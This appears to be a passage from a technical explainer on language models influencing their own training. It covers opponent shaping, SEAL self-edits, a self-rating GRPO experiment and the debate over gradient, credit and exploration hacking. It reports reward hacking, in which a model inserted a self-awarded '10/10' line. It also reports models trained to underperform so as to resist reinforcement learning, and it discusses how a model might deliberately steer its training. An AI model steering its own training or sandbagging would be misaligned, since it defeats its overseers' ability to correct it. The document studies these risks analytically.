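Instead of selecting between learners, an objective can include a future learning step explicitly. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), or LOLA, does this for two agents with parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The first agent maximises its expected return after the second has made one ordinary update, Δθ₂:

V¹(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V¹(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂·∇₂V¹(θ₁, θ₂)

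The opponent's update, Δθ₂, depends on how the first agent plays, and therefore on the first agent's parameters, θ₁. Differentiating through that update adds (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁)ᵀ∇₂V¹ to the first agent's gradient, where V¹ is the first agent's expected return and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the opponent's parameters. This term favours play that changes the opponent's parameters in ways that raise the first agent's return. A language model trained on its own outputs would be in a similar position if we treated its later version as the opponent.

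*COLA* (2022) credits LOLA as one of the first general methods to discover tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also criticises LOLA for assuming that the opponent learns naively, which is false when both players use LOLA. The extra term can then push the agents away from a stable solution, so an agent that shapes a learning process needs an accurate model of it.

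The clearest example for language models is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained to write its own training data (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025).

1. The model reads a context, such as a passage of text, and generates a "self-edit", for instance a list of the passage's implications.
2. The trainer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without access to it, and its accuracy determines the reward.
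4. Reinforcement learning makes successful self-edits more likely.

The reward is the updated model's performance, J(θ′). Multiplying the self-edit's score by this reward gives the first term of the gradient derived above. Zweiger and colleagues treat the reward as fixed with respect to θ, which leaves out the second term.

| Method | Credits sampled outputs for performance after the update | Differentiates through the update |
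|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | No | No |
| MAML, original version | No | Yes |
| E-MAML | Yes | Yes |
| SEAL | Yes | No |

SEAL raised accuracy on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, from 33.5% to 47.0%, and its training data worked better than data written by GPT-4.1. A smaller experiment measures the effect of the credit more directly. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters chose data transformations and training settings for visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. It was tested with five self-edits for each of eight puzzles, both before and after reinforcement learning. The number of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 8 of 40 (20%) to 29 of 40 (72.5%). Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

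Training was unstable with both PPO and GRPO, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on its successful self-edits instead. They also had to grade every self-edit with the current model, because data that helped an earlier version might not help a later one.

SEAL deliberately reveals an incentive that is hidden in ordinary training, and the limits on a self-edit determine how the model can act on that incentive. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including changes to the software around the model. Both projects limit self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

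### Sixty runs of a model that rated itself

In October 2026, Zhong published an experiment in which a model's outputs set the size of its updates without earning a reward for doing so. Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, including some on AI risk, its own welfare and moral dilemmas. It then rated each answer from 0 to 9 without any criteria. The rating became the answer's reward in GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt and 600 updates. The rating reply earned a reward only for naming a valid number, so nothing directly trained the model to give higher ratings.

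Zhong ran the experiment 60 times. In half of the runs, Zhong told the model when asking for a rating that it was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, Zhong only asked for the rating.

All runs used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some described bliss or love for the universe, one became a Party loyalist, and another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while trained versions claimed other identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. The original model also always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. After training, many versions claimed human-like feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to be suffering.

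In this set-up, a single sampled digit can determine whether a group of answers produces any update, even though the trainer does not reward or penalise the choice of digit. Suppose 15 answers in a group get a 9 and one gets a 5. With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the 15 answers each have an advantage of +0.26, and the other has −3.87. If the model had drawn a 9 for that answer too, every advantage would have been zero.

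The ratings can also change during training, because the same weights produce both the answers and the ratings. If the model starts to favour a style and then rates it highly, the next updates strengthen that style further. The model can also learn to write answers that get high ratings. In one run, it inserted a sentence saying its work was complete and worth "a full Band 10/10". This is ordinary reward hacking, because the answer's tokens are credited with the rating.

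Zhong describes the experiment as "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question, which inflated how often they claimed to be conscious or have feelings, so Zhong also reported results without the models that did this most. Zhong thinks a model of this size is probably not a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally), but adds that we do not understand the question well.

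The experiment is good evidence that a training loop with self-ratings can amplify small differences between runs, but not that the models were trying to shape themselves. Rerunning it with ratings from a frozen copy of the original model would remove the feedback from changing ratings, leaving the effects of sampling and the copy's preferences. Random ratings would show how much divergence comes from drift alone.

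The direction of change across runs can also help separate random drift from consistent pressure. If chance alone moved a trait that started at 50%, the trait would rise in about 30 of 60 runs, and a rise in 40 or more would be strong evidence of pressure. This test fails for traits that start at zero, such as claims of consciousness here, because they can only rise. For those, we would need to compare the size of the rise with the rise in runs that use random ratings.

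Other set-ups reward the rating itself. In *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?*, Africa and Ting work out conditions under which controlling the reward earns a model more than doing the task. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes how a self-rating model can reinforce its errors even when training doesn't directly reward high ratings. A confidently wrong model gives its mistakes overly positive feedback, which makes them more likely.

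### Whether discrete tokens cause the gap

If discrete tokens caused the cross-update gap, it would disappear when the model's outputs were continuous. Suppose a policy outputs a number y drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and a standard deviation of 1. Every output earns a reward of 1, and there is no baseline. The score is y − θ, so an update moves the mean to

θ′ = θ + α·(y − θ)

With α = 0.1, a draw 1.5 above the mean raises the mean by 0.15. The expected update is zero, but each draw moves the policy towards itself, as with the two outputs *a* and *b*. A baseline of 1 again stops the drift. The same applies to the continuous reasoning tokens that Butt and colleagues trained by adding Gaussian noise.

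The missing credit also has the same form. Let h(θ′) measure performance after the update, and write y as θ + ε, where ε is standard normal noise. The update θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αy then becomes θ′ = θ + αε, so the true gradient is E[h′(θ′)]. A trainer that treats the sampled y as fixed data gets only (1 − α)·E[h′(θ′)]. The missing part, α·E[h′(θ′)], equals the score term E[(y − θ)·h(θ′)], and is a tenth of the true gradient when α = 0.1.

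If outputs are continuous, a programmer could recover the missing part by backpropagating through y, while discrete tokens require the score term or a relaxation. All of these methods work only if the objective includes performance after the update, and switching from tokens to vectors doesn't change the objective.

Supervised training gives a second test, because it can use discrete tokens without reinforcement learning. If a trainer fine-tunes a model on text that people wrote, the model's outputs don't affect the data, so there is no cross-update effect to credit. If the trainer instead fine-tunes the model on text sampled from it, the loss is −log π_θ(y), with y fixed. One gradient descent step on this loss is identical to a REINFORCE step with a reward of 1 and no baseline, so it causes the same drift.

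*Questioning the Questions* (2026) gives a practical example of a model that learns from questions it wrote itself. Invalid questions became more common with each round. Filtering the questions by whether the model's answers matched further increased the share of invalid ones in the training data. The model also wrote mathematically equivalent questions in different words, which the usual checks for variety missed.

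The prediction task of Krueger and colleagues extends the test to continuous outputs that the learner does not sample. A prediction still changed the next target, but the gradient of the current error left out that effect.

| Training | Outputs | Can outputs affect later training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on existing text | Discrete | No |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own text | Discrete | Yes |
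| Reinforcement learning on tokens | Discrete | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on noisy vectors | Continuous | Yes |
| Krueger and colleagues' prediction task | Continuous | Yes |

The effect therefore follows from a learner generating or influencing its own training data. Discreteness is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### The dispute over deliberate steering

These effects can occur without the model intending them. Some researchers have asked whether a capable model could steer its own training on purpose, which is usually called gradient hacking. Ngo's *Gradient hacking* gives a preliminary definition in which a model uses knowledge about possible courses of training to influence its training over the medium term. The training algorithm must not use that knowledge when it chooses updates. The influence counts even if it later fades.

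Ngo later changed the terms, using "credit hacking" for the whole category, "exploration hacking" for exploiting how reinforcement learning assigns credit, and "gradient hacking" only for exploiting gradient descent itself. Other writers often still use "gradient hacking" for all of these.

Ordinary training omits the cross-update term, so it does not reward outputs for their effect on later updates and gives a model no direct practice in steering. A model would have to get the ability and the motive from elsewhere, such as general reasoning, knowledge of how training works and goals it had already learned. But if it did steer, no term in the loss would directly penalise this, and training would discourage it only where it lowered the reward.

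Attempts to build an example suggest that steering gradient descent itself is hard. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long discussion among researchers who tried to design an example by hand. They found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) also draws on failed attempts to construct toy examples, and its author admits that the failures could reflect a lack of creativity. Hand-built examples are a limited test because a trained network might contain mechanisms that nobody would think to design.

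The main theoretical obstacle is that gradient descent also changes the parameters that produce the steering. If steering lowers reward, updates weaken it. Ngo accepts that this would eventually stop the steering unless training reached a local optimum, where every small change lowers reward. Ngo thinks local optima are rare in networks with many parameters. He disagrees with an earlier proposal by Evan Hubinger, mainly over whether a model could create new local optima.

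Ngo counters that steering might rely on general reasoning and knowledge that the model also needs for its tasks. The parameters behind these abilities could change slowly while the parameters the steering targets change quickly. Whether this happens depends on how separate the two sets of parameters are, which is an empirical question.

The policy gradient can also be slow to remove a rare behaviour. Suppose one logit controls a behaviour that occurs in 10% of rollouts and lowers the reward by 0.05. The average gradient on that logit is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.0045, and it shrinks as the behaviour becomes rarer. After 1,000 updates with a step size of 1, with this average gradient recomputed each time, the behaviour would still occur in about 2% of rollouts. A behaviour that lowers the reward could therefore last long enough to affect training, although this calculation does not show that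 a model could use it to steer training in a chosen direction.

Ngo expects steering to be easier where training departs from the standard assumptions, such as when a model generates data for its own later training or leaves itself persistent notes. Such a model has more influence over its future inputs, whether or not it uses that influence deliberately.

*Exploration Hacking* (ICML 2026) provides more direct evidence on exploration hacking. It found that models fine-tuned to underperform could often resist reinforcement learning, and that monitoring and other training methods could counter this. It also found that current frontier models can reason about such behaviour but do not pursue it on their own.

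Ngo also doubts that credit hacking will remain a useful category. A model that refuses a highly rewarded but harmful action because it has learned to obey people would meet the definition, since its refusal prevents training from reinforcing that action, but most people would describe this as acting on a learned goal. As models become more capable, more of their behaviour will come from general reasoning that training algorithms do not take into account, so Ngo suggests treating credit hacking as part of the broader problem of misaligned reasoning.
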